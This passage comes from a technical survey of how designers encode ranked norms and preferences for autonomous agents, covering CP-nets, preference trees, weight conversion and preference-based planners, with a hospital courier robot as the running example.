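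Fargier and Mengin use a definition in which a node may hold several variables and no variable appears twice on a branch. They prove that the tree ranks every pair of outcomes strictly if and only if every variable appears on every branch and every table gives a strict order. If the designers left N out of the first branch, qn't and qnt would be incomparable. Comparing two outcomes always takes polynomial time, because the walk down the tree stops at the first node where the outcomes differ.

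A tree can be much larger than a network. With one yes-or-no variable at each node and a branch at every step, a tree for twenty variables needs 1,048,575 nodes. Designers can avoid this by branching only where the order of importance changes. Elsewhere a node can have a single child, and the tables below it can still depend on earlier values. If the order of importance never changes, twenty nodes are enough.

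Trees with one variable per node also cannot express every complete ranking. Earlier, the designers who preferred a notified entry to a needless notification chose the order qn' ≻ q'n ≻ qn ≻ q'n'. A tree with Q at the root would have to rank both outcomes with q above both with q', and a tree with N at the root would have to rank both outcomes with n' above both with n. This order does neither, so Q and N have to share a node.

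### Ranking the norms themselves

The designers have so far ranked variables, but they could instead list the norms in order of priority and use the list to rank the outcomes. Van Benthem, Grossi and Liu develop this idea for contrary-to-duty obligations in *On the Two Faces of Deontics*. Each property on their lists implies the next, and one outcome is at least as good as another if it has every listed property that the other has. A list of n properties therefore sorts the outcomes into at most n + 1 levels, with ties inside each level.

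They apply it to the case of gentle murder, which Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor's logic handled unconvincingly. The list puts the property "no killing" first and "no killing, or gentle killing" second. Outcomes without a killing have both properties, gentle killings have only the second, and violent killings have neither. Not killing therefore ranks strictly above killing gently. If a killing happens anyway, a gentle one is the best remaining outcome. *Priority Structures in Deontic Logic* (2014) combines priority structures like these with Bengt Hansson's best-worlds account of conditional obligation.

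Most norms, such as staying out of the room and arriving on time, do not imply one another. In *Normal Forms for Priority Graphs*, Van Benthem and Grossi distinguish two ways to derive an ordering from ranked properties. The first keeps the rule just described, which leaves two outcomes unranked if each satisfies a norm that the other breaks. The second is lexicographic and ranks two outcomes by the highest-ranked norm on which they differ. When each property implies the next, both rules give the same result.

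With the lexicographic rule, four norms reproduce the robot's tree:

1. Stay out of the room.
2. If you enter, notify the staff.
3. Arrive on time.
4. If you stay out, do not notify the staff.

An outcome satisfies a conditional norm if the condition is false, so norm 2 matters only when the robot enters, and norm 4 only when it stays out. Punctuality ranks above unnecessary notifications but below necessary ones, as the designers wanted. The order of the list is fixed, but the two notification duties can have different priorities because they are separate items.

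A list can also give a conditional duty priority over the duty it depends on, which a CP-net cannot do. The hospital's designers wanted a delivery without an identity check to rank below no delivery, although delivering was still a duty. They can get this ranking by putting "check the patient's identity if you deliver, and leave the patient alone if you do not" first and "deliver" second. From best to worst, the outcomes are then a checked delivery, no delivery with the patient left alone, an unchecked delivery, and a disturbance without a delivery.

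Any ranked list of norms produces a consistent ordering, even if the norms conflict, because the higher norm prevails, but the lower norm still counts as broken. Suppose "eat asparagus with your fingers" ranks above "do not eat with your fingers". A diner who eats asparagus by hand breaks the second norm, so this outcome ranks below eating another dish with cutlery. The list therefore counts against serving asparagus, as in the best-worlds account that Parent criticised. Rewording the general norm to exclude asparagus solves this, as it does in a CP-net.

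A list of norms ranks two outcomes equally if they satisfy the same norms, so it treats every unregulated matter as indifferent and loses the distinction between strong and weak permission. A lexicographic list also gives each norm full priority over all those below it, so violating the room norm counts as worse than any number of late deliveries, even if the designers didn't intend that.

### What each language costs

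| Language | Importance it can express | Ranks every pair? | Comparing two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclic CP-net | A parent over its child, automatically | Not in general | NP-hard in general |
| Conditionally acyclic TCP-net | One variable over another, possibly under a condition | Not in general | NP-hard in general |
| CP-theory | One variable over a set, possibly under a condition | Not in general | PSPACE-complete; still NP-hard if acyclic |
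| Lexicographic preference tree | An order of variables that may depend on earlier values | Yes, if every branch has every variable and every table is strict | Polynomial time |
| Lexicographic list of norms | A fixed order of norms | Yes, with ties | One pass down the list |

Comparing two outcomes in the first three languages is at least as hard as Boutilier and colleagues found it to be in acyclic CP-nets, because each language includes those networks as a special case. Brafman and colleagues left open exactly how hard it is in TCP-nets. As with CP-nets, finding a single undominated outcome requires no comparisons.

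Trees and lists are fast because a single variable or norm decides each comparison. That speed requires full priority throughout, even between goals whose relative importance the designers have never considered. The robot's designers may be sure that the room matters most, but a lexicographic list would also require them to rank the medicine against the blood sample. A CP-theory can give the room full priority and leave the other two goals unranked.

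## Converting an ordering into weights

Most planners and constraint solvers minimize total cost, so designers who have written a network may still need numbers. For example, PDDL3, a standard language for planning problems, scores plans with a numerical formula. Some solvers work directly on qualitative preferences, but according to *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021), they share the drawback of needing to test dominance between outcomes. Designers can convert any acyclic network into numbers that respect all its preferences, but doing so also ranks or ties pairs of outcomes that they had left unranked.

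### Penalties for the courier robot

Suppose the courier robot's designers give each kind of failure a penalty, and the robot minimises the total. The penalty is 4 for entering the restricted room, 2 for lateness and 1 for a notification error (notifying needlessly, or failing to notify after entering).

| Outcome | Failures | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| qn't | none | 0 |
| qnt | wrong notification | 1 |
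| qn't' | late | 2 |
| qnt' | wrong notification, late | 3 |
| q'nt | entry | 4 |
| q'n't | entry, wrong notification | 5 |
| q'nt' | entry, late | 6 |
| q'n't' | all three | 7 |

To find which other penalties are consistent with the network, call the three penalties c_N, c_T and c_Q. The rows for N and T require only that c_N and c_T are positive. As with the earlier weights for Q and N, Q's row requires a larger penalty for entering than for a wrong notification, so c_Q > c_N.

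If the designers also state that Q matters more than T, staying out and arriving late must rank above entering and arriving on time whenever N has the same value in both outcomes. This is hardest to satisfy when the robot notifies the staff in both. The total penalty is then c_N + c_T for staying out and c_Q for entering, so c_Q must be greater than c_N + c_T. Penalties of 1, 2 and 4 meet this condition if c_Q is 4.

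Without the statement about importance, nothing in the network limits the lateness penalty. The designers could raise it to 6, leaving the others at 1 and 4, and the totals would still be consistent with every row. But qn't' (stay out, silent, late) would then have a total penalty of 6 and q'nt (enter, notify, on time) a total of 4, so the robot would enter the room. With a lateness penalty of 2, it stays out, so whoever sets the penalty makes a decision that the network's authors did not make.

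Using one penalty for both kinds of wrong notification restricts the possible rankings further. The designers wanted punctuality to matter more than avoiding a needless notification but less than giving a necessary one, so the notification penalty c_N would have to be both below and above the lateness penalty c_T, which is impossible. Three fixed penalties can produce only six of the fourteen strict rankings that satisfy the network. If the designers instead set the penalty at 1 for a needless notification and 3 for a missing one, keeping lateness at 2 and entry at 4, the totals match the ranking they wanted. Varying these four penalties can produce all fourteen rankings.

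### Utilities whose terms share variables

The notification penalty now depends on both Q and N, and Q also has a term of its own:

U = f_Q(Q) + f_N(Q, N) + f_T(T)

This is a generalised additive utility, a sum whose terms may share variables. Bacchus and Grove (1995, online 2013) showed in *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* that a utility can be written this way exactly when the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries over outcomes that have the same joint probabilities for the variables in each term.

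Adding separate terms for health and wealth can misrepresent how a person values gambles. For example, a person might value being healthy and wealthy at 5, only healthy at 2, only wealthy at 1, and neither at 0. A lottery that makes all four combinations equally likely has an average value of 2, while one that gives an even chance of both or neither averages 2.5. Health and wealth each have a probability of one half in both lotteries, so a sum of separate terms would have to value the lotteries equally. Weights of 2 for health and 1 for wealth still reproduce the order of the four outcomes, so plain weights can be good enough for choices whose results are certain, even when they are wrong for gambles.

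A UCP-net, which Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001, online 2013) introduced in *UCP-Networks*, is an acyclic CP-net with numbers in its tables. Each variable has one term, which covers the variable and its parents, and the utility is the sum of the terms. For the numbers to respect the arrows, each variable must dominate its children. If x₁ is a better value of X than x₂, given the values u of X's parents, then

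f_X(x₁, u) − f_X(x₂, u) ≥ Σᵢ [f_Yᵢ(yᵢ, x₂, …) − f_Yᵢ(yᵢ, x₁, …)].

The Yᵢ are X's children, the dots stand for the children's other parents, and the inequality must hold for every combination of their values. Making X worse must lower X's own term by at least as much as it could add to the children's terms. For the robot, entering lowers Q's term by 4 and can raise N's by at most 1. If the two amounts were equal, a notified entry would tie with a needless notification, so preserving a strict preference requires a strict inequality.

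Checking every combination takes time exponential in the size of each variable's neighbourhood. Boutilier and colleagues give a quicker test, which compares the smallest difference that X can make in its own term with the sum of the largest differences its children can make in theirs. Weights that pass this test always meet the exact condition, but weights that fail it may meet the condition too. If the designers raised the penalty for a missing notification to 6, the weights would fail the quick test, because 6 is more than 4. They would still meet the exact condition, since a missing notification makes entering worse and so gives the robot no reason to enter.

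The forward sweep still finds the best outcome in a UCP-net in linear time, and comparing two outcomes also takes linear time. Other generalised additive utilities allow equally fast comparisons, but finding the best outcome can take exponential time if their terms overlap heavily. However, UCP-nets cannot represent some utility functions. For example, no UCP-net over two yes-or-no variables A and B can assign 9 to ab, 1 to ab', 2 to a'b and 8 to a'b', because the preferred value of each variable depends on the other. Designers can merge such variables into one, as in a CP-net.

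Brafman, Domshlak and Kogan proved in *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* (2004, online 2012) that suitable numbers exist for every acyclic CP-net, using one term for each variable together with its parents. A program finds them by writing one linear inequality for each case of the dominance condition and passing the list to a standard linear solver. Unconditional importance statements add inequalities without enlarging the terms, as long as the preference and importance arrows together form no cycle. If importance depends on a third variable, the terms may have to include that variable too. Any solution is acceptable, and the inequalities provide no basis for choosing among them.

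### Weights from the shape of the graph

A simpler method calculates weights directly from the arrows. Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues (2003, online 2009), in *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences*, convert a CP-net into soft constraints, which attach a penalty to a combination of values instead of forbidding it. The best value in each table row has a penalty of 0, the next best 1, and so on, and the program multiplies these penalties by the variable's weight. It works from the bottom of the graph upwards:

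1. A variable with no children has a weight of 1.
2. For any other variable, multiply each child's weight by the number of values the child can take, and add up the results.

For the robot, N and T each have a weight of 1. Q has one child with two values, so its weight is 2. The totals preserve all 22 rankings in the network. If no variable has more than a fixed number of parents, the construction takes polynomial time.

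The weights make all six incomparable pairs comparable. Three become ties, including a late delivery versus a needless notification. In the other three, including qn't' at 1 versus q'nt at 2, the weights favor staying out of the room. The robot now avoids the room because Q has a child in the graph and T does not, although nobody said that the room matters more than the deadline.

Adding detail elsewhere can reverse this choice. Suppose the designers add two yes-or-no variables under T, one for whether the robot telephones the ward and one for whether it logs a reason for the delay. The preferred value of each depends on whether the delivery is late. T's weight rises to 4, while Q's stays at 2. Even if the robot handles the call and the log correctly, staying out and arriving late now carries a penalty of 4, and entering carries a penalty of 2. The robot therefore enters the restricted room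 because the designers added two minor procedures.

Domshlak and colleagues also describe a lexicographic version, which gives each outcome a list of scores, one per variable. It leaves no ties between different outcomes, so it ranks every incomparable pair strictly. The robot stays out of the room if Q is listed before T and goes in if T is listed first. Domshlak and colleagues suggest that ties may be more reasonable because they leave the choice to the user. The user gets that choice only if the solver reports all the tied outcomes instead of returning the first one it finds.

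Both versions need an acyclic network. For networks with cycles, *Hard and soft constraints for reasoning about qualitative conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Prestwich and colleagues, 2006) showed that ordinary hard constraints are enough to model the optimal outcomes, but they do not give every outcome a score. If designers have a ranking that respects their network and then learn that some outcomes are impossible, they can delete those outcomes and keep the rest of the ranking. Laing and colleagues point out that the shortened ranking still respects the constrained network.

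### Full priority and repeated violations

Suppose that k yes-or-no norms have a strict order of priority, and that breaking any norm is worse than breaking all the lower ones together. The smallest positive whole-number weights that satisfy this are 1 for the lowest norm, 2 for the next, and 4 for the third, since its weight must exceed 1 + 2. Each weight is one more than the sum of those below it, so the weights double at every step and the top norm's weight is 2ᵏ⁻¹, which is 524,288 for twenty norms.

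Weights grow even faster if norms have degrees of violation. If each norm can be satisfied, slightly broken or badly broken, with penalties of zero, one or two times its weight, the weights triple at each step and the twentieth exceeds a billion. With more than 53 yes-or-no norms, rounding can also drop violations of the lowest-weighted norms from a total, because standard 64-bit floating-point numbers represent every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³.

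Weights do not need to grow this fast to give each parent priority over its child. In a chain of twenty yes-or-no variables, each weight only has to exceed the one immediately below it, so the numbers from 1 to 20 are enough. The soft-constraint method gives the top variable a weight of 524,288 because it doubles the weight at every step. This gives each variable priority over all its descendants combined, which the CP-net does not specify. In the chain of entry, notification and record, the method assigns weights of 4, 2 and 1, so one entry is worse than the two lower violations combined. Weights of 5, 4 and 2 also respect the network, but they make one entry better than the two lower violations.

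If the designers do want full priority, many solvers let them put penalties on separate levels. The solver then compares totals on a lower level only when the higher levels tie. In *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming*, Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2025) use such levels to test whether the most preferred solutions to a set of rules all have some property. The solver first maximises a solution's weight, then looks for a counterexample among the best solutions. The preferences themselves use summed weights. Alviano et al. acknowledge that these do not handle priority directly, so users have to adjust the numbers to obtain it.

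Levels also help when an agent can break a norm more than once. On a shift with several deliveries, the robot's penalties no longer give staying out of the room priority over punctuality. Two late deliveries carry a total penalty of 4, the same as one entry, and three carry 6, so the robot would enter once if that let it make three deliveries on time. If a shift has at most ten deliveries and at most one wrong notification, an entry penalty of 22 would restore the priority, but no fixed penalty is large enough if the number of deliveries has no limit.

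The designers could instead apply a penalty of 2 once to any shift with a late delivery, but after the first delay the robot would have no reason to hurry with the rest. With separate levels, the robot first minimises the number of entries and then the number of late deliveries, so every delay still counts, but the robot never makes an extra entry to avoid delays, however many there are.

### Keeping a set of utilities

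Designers can keep every set of penalties that fits their statements, rather than choosing one, and rank one outcome above another only if it ranks higher under every set. For the robot's original network, this gives the same 22 rankings as the CP-net. Staying out is better than entering under some sets but worse under others, so the two remain unranked. If the designers then state that the room matters more than the deadline, they eliminate the sets under which entering is better, leaving only those under which the robot should stay out.

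The form of the utilities still matters. If every set of utilities has a single penalty for both needless and missing notifications, a designer who says that lateness is worse than a needless notification also unintentionally says that it is worse than a missing one. Separate penalties avoid this.

When different sets of weights make different options best, Boutilier and colleagues propose using minimax regret. The regret of an option under one set of weights is how much worse it is than the best option under those weights. The agent finds each option's largest regret under any set and chooses the option for which this is smallest. Suppose the weight against arriving late is between 1 and 6 and the weight against entering is between 3 and 8. Staying out and arriving late could be worse than entering by at most 6 − 3 = 3. Entering could be worse by as much as 8 − 1 = 7, so the robot stays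 out.

This rule can choose badly if the bounds are poorly chosen. Say a cautious designer raises the upper limit on lateness from 6 to 12 to express less certainty about it. The maximum regret of staying out becomes 9 and the robot enters, even though the designer did not mean that lateness matters more.

Asking a question is often better than relying on the bounds. Boutilier and colleagues choose the question whose least helpful answer reduces the maximum regret the most. With the original bounds, asking whether the penalty for lateness exceeds 3 might not help, because a yes leaves the maximum regret at 3. Asking whether lateness is worse than entering reduces it to zero whichever answer the designers give, so the most useful question here requires them only to order the two. Boutilier and colleagues note that their method considers one question at a time, so it can overlook questions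 that help only in combination.

Brafman and colleagues use a related procedure to help people choose flights. Their program finds one utility that fits the user's qualitative statements and shows the ten flights it scores highest. The user picks the best of the ten, which gives the program nine more inequalities to use in calculating a new utility. In tests with real flights between New York and Boston and simulated users, the program ranked the user's favourite flight first straight away in 73 per cent of cases and within three rounds in 89 per cent. Utilities with plain additive weights needed many more rounds. The comparison gives the richer utilities an advantage, because the simulated users had exactly the conditional preferences that those utilities assume.

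### When numbers are the better statement

Weights are also useful when designers know how much of one thing they would give up for another. Earlier, the designers thought that ten punctual deliveries would justify entering the room but that two would not. Stating this as comparisons between outcomes took 46 statements. With weights, the designers need only one condition, that the penalty for entering be greater than the penalty for two late deliveries and less than the penalty for ten. If each late delivery has a penalty of 2, an entry penalty of 9 meets the condition, and the robot enters to prevent five delays but not four. The designers never specified that limit, but they may prefer a reasonable limit to a robot that cannot decide about any number from three to nine.

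Weights rank every pair of outcomes and make comparisons quick, so an agent can also act without waiting for a person or a long search. Expected utility, the usual basis for choosing when results are uncertain, also requires numbers.

Numbers from different people or different norms are comparable only if they share a scale. Alviano and colleagues keep a separate score for each person or aspect and combine the scores when a question involves several of them. In their example, Mary gives the cinema 40 and pizza 20, while Bob gives the cinema 10 and pizza 40. Each shared plan gets the lower of their two scores, so pizza beats the cinema by 20 to 10. If Mary had given the cinema 4 and pizza 2, her order would be the same, but the cinema would win by 4 to 2. Designers who combine penalties from a safety team and a delivery team therefore have to agree on what one point means.

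The designers also have to avoid counting the same harm twice. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* defines the value of one thing given another as the value of both together minus the value of the second alone. Suppose the robot's penalty of 4 for entering includes 3 for disturbing the staff. If the designers later add disturbance as a variable with its own penalty of 3, they should reduce the entry penalty to 1 when the entry causes a disturbance, leaving only the penalty for breaking the rule itself. Otherwise the total penalty for that entry would be 7.

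The paper builds a generalised additive utility from such values, with one term for each variable given its direct effects. A UCP-net groups a variable with its parents in the preference graph, whereas this method groups it with its children in a causal graph. The causal graph has to include every shared effect of the variables, such as a side effect that two medicines produce only in combination. If it does, designers can use the method to identify which numbers to revise when the facts change. If the hospital found that entering the room did not disturb anyone, the designers would remove the arrow from entry to disturbance and reassess only the term for entry.

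## Planning with ranked goals

A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions with known preconditions and effects, and a goal that must hold in the final state. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from the initial state to reach a state where the goal holds.

So far, the courier robot's designers have known which outcomes were feasible. A planning robot has to search for a plan to find out whether it can stay out of the restricted room and still deliver on time. Its designers may also care about the order of events, such as whether it notifies the staff before entering, which a description of the final outcome can miss.

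### Preferences over the final state

When a classical planner cannot reach its goal, it reports failure, and the user must either give up or change the goal and try again. Brafman and Chernyavsky (2005), in *Planning with goal preferences and constraints*, instead let the user state constraints and preferences over the possible goal states. Their planner, PrefPlan, looks for a plan that reaches the most desirable feasible state. It treats planning as constraint satisfaction, which means finding values for a set of variables that break no constraint. In outline, it works as follows:

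1. Set a maximum number of steps.
2. Create variables for the action at each step and for the facts that are true after it. Add constraints that link each action to its preconditions and effects.
3. Assign the goal variables first, taking parents before children and more important variables before less important ones. Try better values before worse ones.
4. Search for actions that produce those final values. If there are none, go back and try the next values.

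Suppose that each of the robot's actions takes one step, whether it is moving, notifying the staff or handing over the medicine. The route through the restricted room takes two moves and the corridor route takes four. A delivery is on time if the handover happens by the fourth step. The robot will have left the room by the end, so the final state needs facts that record whether it ever entered, whether it notified anyone and whether it was late.

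The designers stated that Q (the room) matters more than T (the deadline). With a limit of five steps, PrefPlan first tries q, n' and t. No plan satisfies all three, because the corridor route takes five steps including the handover. PrefPlan then changes t to t' and finds the corridor plan.

As in branch and bound, trying better values first makes this first plan undominated. But the guarantee covers only the outcomes that the robot can reach within the step limit:

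| Step limit | First plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Take the corridor, hand over | qn't' (stay out, silent, late) |
| 4 | Notify, cross the room, hand over | q'nt (enter, notify, on time) |
| 3 | Cross the room, hand over | q'n't (enter, silent, on time) |

When limited to three steps, the robot enters without telling anyone, because a notification takes a step. The plan does not show whether a norm was impossible to keep or only needed more steps.

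Raising the limit until the outcome stops improving is sensible, but it does not prove that no better plan exists. A plan for reaching a given final state never needs to visit the same state twice, so with m yes-or-no facts, 2ᵐ − 1 steps are always enough. For twenty facts, that is 1,048,575 steps, far too many to encode. Designers who know the building can usually work out a much lower safe limit from the map.

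A higher limit also makes each failed attempt slower. Before PrefPlan can reject a combination of goal values, it must show that no plan within the limit achieves it, which can take longer than finding a plan. Brafman and Chernyavsky tested their algorithm extensively in configuration planning, which was then a new domain for such experiments.

Designers sometimes want to combine a CP-net with another kind of objective, such as having the robot complete as many deliveries as possible. Alviano, Romero and Schaub (2019), in *On the Integration of CP-nets in ASPRIN*, added CP-nets to a framework that allows such combinations. The framework uses answer set programming, in which a solver finds the sets of facts that fit a collection of logical rules.

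### Choosing among plans written in advance

Many agents select from plans written in advance instead of searching for new ones. In the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, a program stores what the agent takes to be true (beliefs), what it wants (desires) and the plans it has committed to (intentions). Designers write the plans as rules, each with a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of steps, which may include further goals. If several rules apply, the agent typically uses the first one in the file, so the designers' preferences are implicit in the order of the rules.

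*Integrating CP-Nets in Reactive BDI Agents*, by Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers, makes these preferences explicit in a CP-net where each variable is a goal with the values "adopt" and "avoid". Before the agent runs, a program combines the network with the rules and writes a new script in which the preferred rules come first. The running agent then follows the script without reasoning about preferences. In an earlier proposal by Visser and colleagues, the agent consulted the preferences during each decision, which made it less reactive.

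For example, the robot might have one rule for delivering medicine by the corridor and another for delivering it through the room. The network ranks avoiding the goal of entering the room above adopting it, so the new script lists the corridor rule first. If the robot believes that the corridor is blocked, that rule does not apply, and the robot uses the room rule.

Sorting the rules is harder when a preference depends on a decision the agent makes later. In the paper's example, someone prefers not to pay online, but if they do pay online, they prefer to be paying for travel. The agent decides whether to travel before it decides how to pay, so it cannot yet check whether the payment will be online. The program therefore works out in advance which goals each plan will certainly lead to, which it might lead to, and which higher goals it might serve. A goal is certain if every path from the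 plan down through its sub-goals passes through it. This analysis requires that the rules contain no loops.

A script must list its rules in sequence, even where the CP-net leaves them unranked. Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers (2020), in *Integrating Preferences in Reactive BDI Agents*, describe the conversion as inferring a sequential order from a partial one. If the designers have not said whether the room matters more than the deadline, the listing order determines which route the robot takes. If the program also listed the rules it could have swapped, designers could see where this has happened.

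*Declarative Preferences in Reactive BDI Agents* (2020) extends the method from goals to states of affairs, such as whether the medicine is late. One plan can end differently in different situations, so the program generates each plan's possible outcomes, selects some to represent the plan and sorts the plans by them. The order therefore depends on which outcomes it selects. *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents*, by the same researchers, studies goals that leave details open when the agent adopts them, such as a robot's goal to deliver medicine by an unspecified route.

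All these agents choose among plans that somebody has already written, so they will miss the best plan if nobody has written it.

### Preferences over the course of a plan

The final state does not always show whether the robot behaved well. If it records only that the robot notified the staff, then giving notice on the way out leads to the same outcome as giving notice before entering. To distinguish them, designers need preferences about the plan's trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Researchers usually write these in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic:

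- **next(p):** p is true in the next state.
- **always(p):** p is true in every state from now on.
- **eventually(p):** p is true now or in some later state.
- **until(p, r):** r becomes true at some point, and p is true in every state before that.

"Never enter the room before notifying the staff" becomes always(in room → notified), provided that "notified" stays true once the robot has given notice. The formula until(not in room, notified) is too strict because it requires a notification at some point. A robot that stays out of the room and never notifies the staff violates it, even though the designers want that behavior most.

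*Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming* (Son and Pontelli, 2005) introduced PP, a language for expressing preferences about states, actions and whole trajectories. Users can also rank these preferences by priority.

Son and Pontelli point out that preferences about actions and preferences about states are not always equivalent. Someone who wants to get to school cheaply could express a preference about actions by asking for a plan that includes walking, or a preference about states by asking for one in which no car or taxi ever becomes available. Son and Pontelli's planner translates the problem into a logic program with a maximum plan length, and each solution of the program corresponds to a plan.

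Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011), in *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, modified and extended PP to create LPP. An LPP preference can rank several properties of a trajectory and give each a value that shows how far it is from the ideal. The values can be numbers, with 0 as the ideal, or words. The robot's designers could write:

always(not in room) [best] ≫ always(in room → notified) [good] ≫ eventually(notified) [bad]

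A plan receives the value of the first property it satisfies, or "worst" if it satisfies none. Staying out is best, entering after giving notice is good, entering and giving notice later is bad, and entering without ever giving notice is worst.

LPP offers several ways to combine preferences. "And" gives a plan the worst of its values, and "or" gives it the best. Users can also add up numerical values or compare plans lexicographically. In the paper's main example, Claire wants to be at home and no longer hungry. She prefers spaghetti to pizza and pizza to crêpes, and she has a separate preference for meals that take little time:

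| Plan | Food | Time | Worse of the two | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook crêpes at home | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Buy ingredients and cook spaghetti | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Eat spaghetti at a restaurant | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Order a pizza | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The pizza is best under both "and" and the sum. If food has lexicographic priority, the restaurant is best and the pizza comes third. Another option, called leximin in LPP, compares each plan's best-satisfied preference first. It ranks cooking spaghetti above cooking crêpes because the spaghetti is ideal on food, even though it does very badly on time. This option is risky for norms, since perfect compliance with one norm could outweigh a serious violation of another.

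Bienvenu and colleagues introduced values because purely ordinal preferences combine in only a few ways and leave many outcomes incomparable. With values, LPP ranks every pair of plans, allowing ties. However, like numerical penalties, the values must share a scale, even if they are words. Suppose the designers label a late delivery "bad" and combine punctuality with the room preference using "and". The corridor plan is then bad overall because it is late, while notifying the staff and crossing the room is good overall, so the robot enters. By labeling lateness "bad", the designers have decided the trade-off between the room and the deadline. If they want the room preference to take priority, they should combine the two preferences lexicographically.

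### Searching with temporal preferences

A planner could build complete plans and then evaluate them, but that would waste a great deal of work. Bienvenu and colleagues instead update each formula as the plan grows, using a technique called progression. After each state, the planner replaces the formula with whatever remains to be satisfied:

- A plain fact becomes true or false.
- next(p) becomes p.
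- always(p) becomes "p holds here, and always(p) from the next state".
- eventually(p) becomes "p holds here, or eventually(p) from the next state".
- until(p, r) becomes "r holds here, or p holds here and until(p, r) from the next state".

While the robot is in the corridor, always(in room → notified) stays the same. If the robot enters without giving notice, the formula becomes false and no later action can make it true again. Once the robot gives notice, eventually(notified) becomes true and stays true. The planner therefore does not need to check earlier states. Progression can make a formula exponentially longer, though simplifying it at each step greatly reduces this growth in practice.

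The PPLAN planner uses progression to give every partial plan two values. The optimistic value is what the plan would be worth if every property not yet ruled out came true, and the pessimistic value is what it would be worth if every property not yet secured failed. If a robot has entered without notice, the optimistic value is "bad", because the robot may still notify the staff, and the pessimistic value is "worst".

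PPLAN always extends the partial plan with the best optimistic value, breaking ties by pessimistic value and then by length. The first plan it returns is the best within the length limit, because adding actions can never improve an optimistic value. If a better plan existed, the partial plans leading to it would have had better optimistic values, and PPLAN would have extended them first.

The length limit is necessary because optimistic values can favor partial plans that cannot succeed. If somebody has closed the corridor, every partial plan in which the robot stays out of the room still has the value "best", even though none can get the robot to the ward. PPLAN has to try them all, up to the limit, before it tries plans in which the robot enters the room. Without a limit, it could forever extend plans in which the robot moves back and forth outside the room.

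Bienvenu and colleagues tested PPLAN on 60 versions of the dinner problem, most with optimal plans of six steps or fewer. They compared it with breadth-first search, which tries shorter plans before longer ones, and depth-first search, which follows one plan as far as it can before backing up. PPLAN expanded fewer partial plans than both in 55 cases. In one typical case, it expanded 29, against 1,975 for breadth-first search and 1,113 for depth-first search. The test conditions favoured the two simpler methods, because the researchers gave them the value of the best plan in advance and stopped each search as soon as it found a plan that good.

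PPLAN did worst when the best available plan was short but not ideal, because it found that plan quickly but then had to rule out anything better. Simple rules about sensible behaviour excluded plans with two drives in a row, or with food that Claire did not eat immediately. These rules cut the number of partial plans from 16,878 to 340 in one case and from 51,753 to 8,157 in the hardest case. PPLAN was a proof of concept, and Bienvenu and colleagues acknowledge that it was slower than the leading planners of its time.

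Adding temporal preferences leaves planning in the same complexity class. If every fact is either true or false and plans can have any length, deciding whether a plan with a given temporal property exists is PSPACE-complete, as ordinary planning is. With a polynomial limit on plan length, it is NP-complete. However, temporal properties can require longer plans, because the robot may have to return to a state it has already visited.

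### Violation weights in PDDL3

PDDL is the standard language of the International Planning Competition. In *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, Gerevini and Long extended it with hard and soft constraints on trajectories. They considered a qualitative approach to conflicts between preferences but chose a simpler quantitative one, in which the user gives each preference a violation weight and the planner minimises the total weight of the violations. PDDL3 has the advantages and drawbacks of weights, but its formulas can describe what happens during a plan.

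The language has fixed operators instead of freely nested temporal formulas. One of them, sometime-before, matches the robot's rule exactly: if the robot is in the room in some state, it must have notified the staff in an earlier one. A robot that never enters satisfies it. Another operator, within, sets a deadline. The designers could use the penalties from the previous section:

| Preference | Weight |
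|---|---|
| Always stay out of the room | 4 |
| Notify the staff before any entry | 3 |
| Deliver within four steps | 2 |
| Do not notify the staff without entering | 1 |

The corridor plan then costs 2, crossing the room after a notification costs 4, and crossing it without one costs 7.

Small differences in how a preference is written change how PDDL3 counts violations. If one preference covers all the restricted rooms, the penalty is 4 whether the robot enters one room or five. If the designers write a separate preference for each room, the penalty is 4 for each room the robot enters, but entering the same room twice adds no further penalty. To penalise every unannounced entry, the designers can attach the notification preference to the action of entering, because PDDL3 counts a violated precondition preference each time the action occurs.

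### Compiling temporal preferences

PPLAN can use progression to determine which preferences have failed, but not how close the others are to success. Suppose Claire wants to clean the kitchen at some point and eat pizza at some point. A plan that has achieved neither has the same optimistic value as one that has achieved both, because she could still do both later. Planners for ordinary goals avoid this problem with heuristics, which quickly estimate how many more actions a goal needs.

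Compilation makes those heuristics available by turning temporal preferences into preferences about the final state. Baier, Fritz and colleagues describe the method in *Beyond Classical Planning*. For each preference, the compiler builds an automaton, a small machine that changes state as the plan proceeds and ends in an accepting state if the plan satisfies the preference. The compiler then adds the automaton's state to the facts of the planning problem and changes the actions so that they update that state. The result is an ordinary planning problem with some extra facts.

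The automaton for the rule about notice needs only two states, "kept" and "broken", and starts in "kept". The compiler adds an effect to the action of entering the room, so that if the robot has not notified the staff, the state changes to "broken" and stays there. The temporal preference is now a preference for ending in "kept".

Designers can also include such facts in a CP-net. For example, they could give N the values "notified before entering", "notified only afterwards" and "never notified", and rank them in that order for a robot that enters. For a robot that stays out, they could rank "never notified" first, since any notice would be needless. PrefPlan can then plan with a preference about timing without anyone having to supply weights.

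Baier and McIlraith (2007), in *On Domain-Independent Heuristics for Planning with Qualitative Preferences*, built HPLAN-QP, a planner that compiles LPP preferences. It estimates the distance to each goal by assuming that actions never make facts false, which makes the problem much easier. They compared four search strategies with PPLAN on 17 dinner problems. The most successful strategy pursued the most preferred property first and used distance to the goal to break ties. It visited between 3 and 145 states per problem, always fewer than PPLAN, which visited more than 20,000 on six of them.

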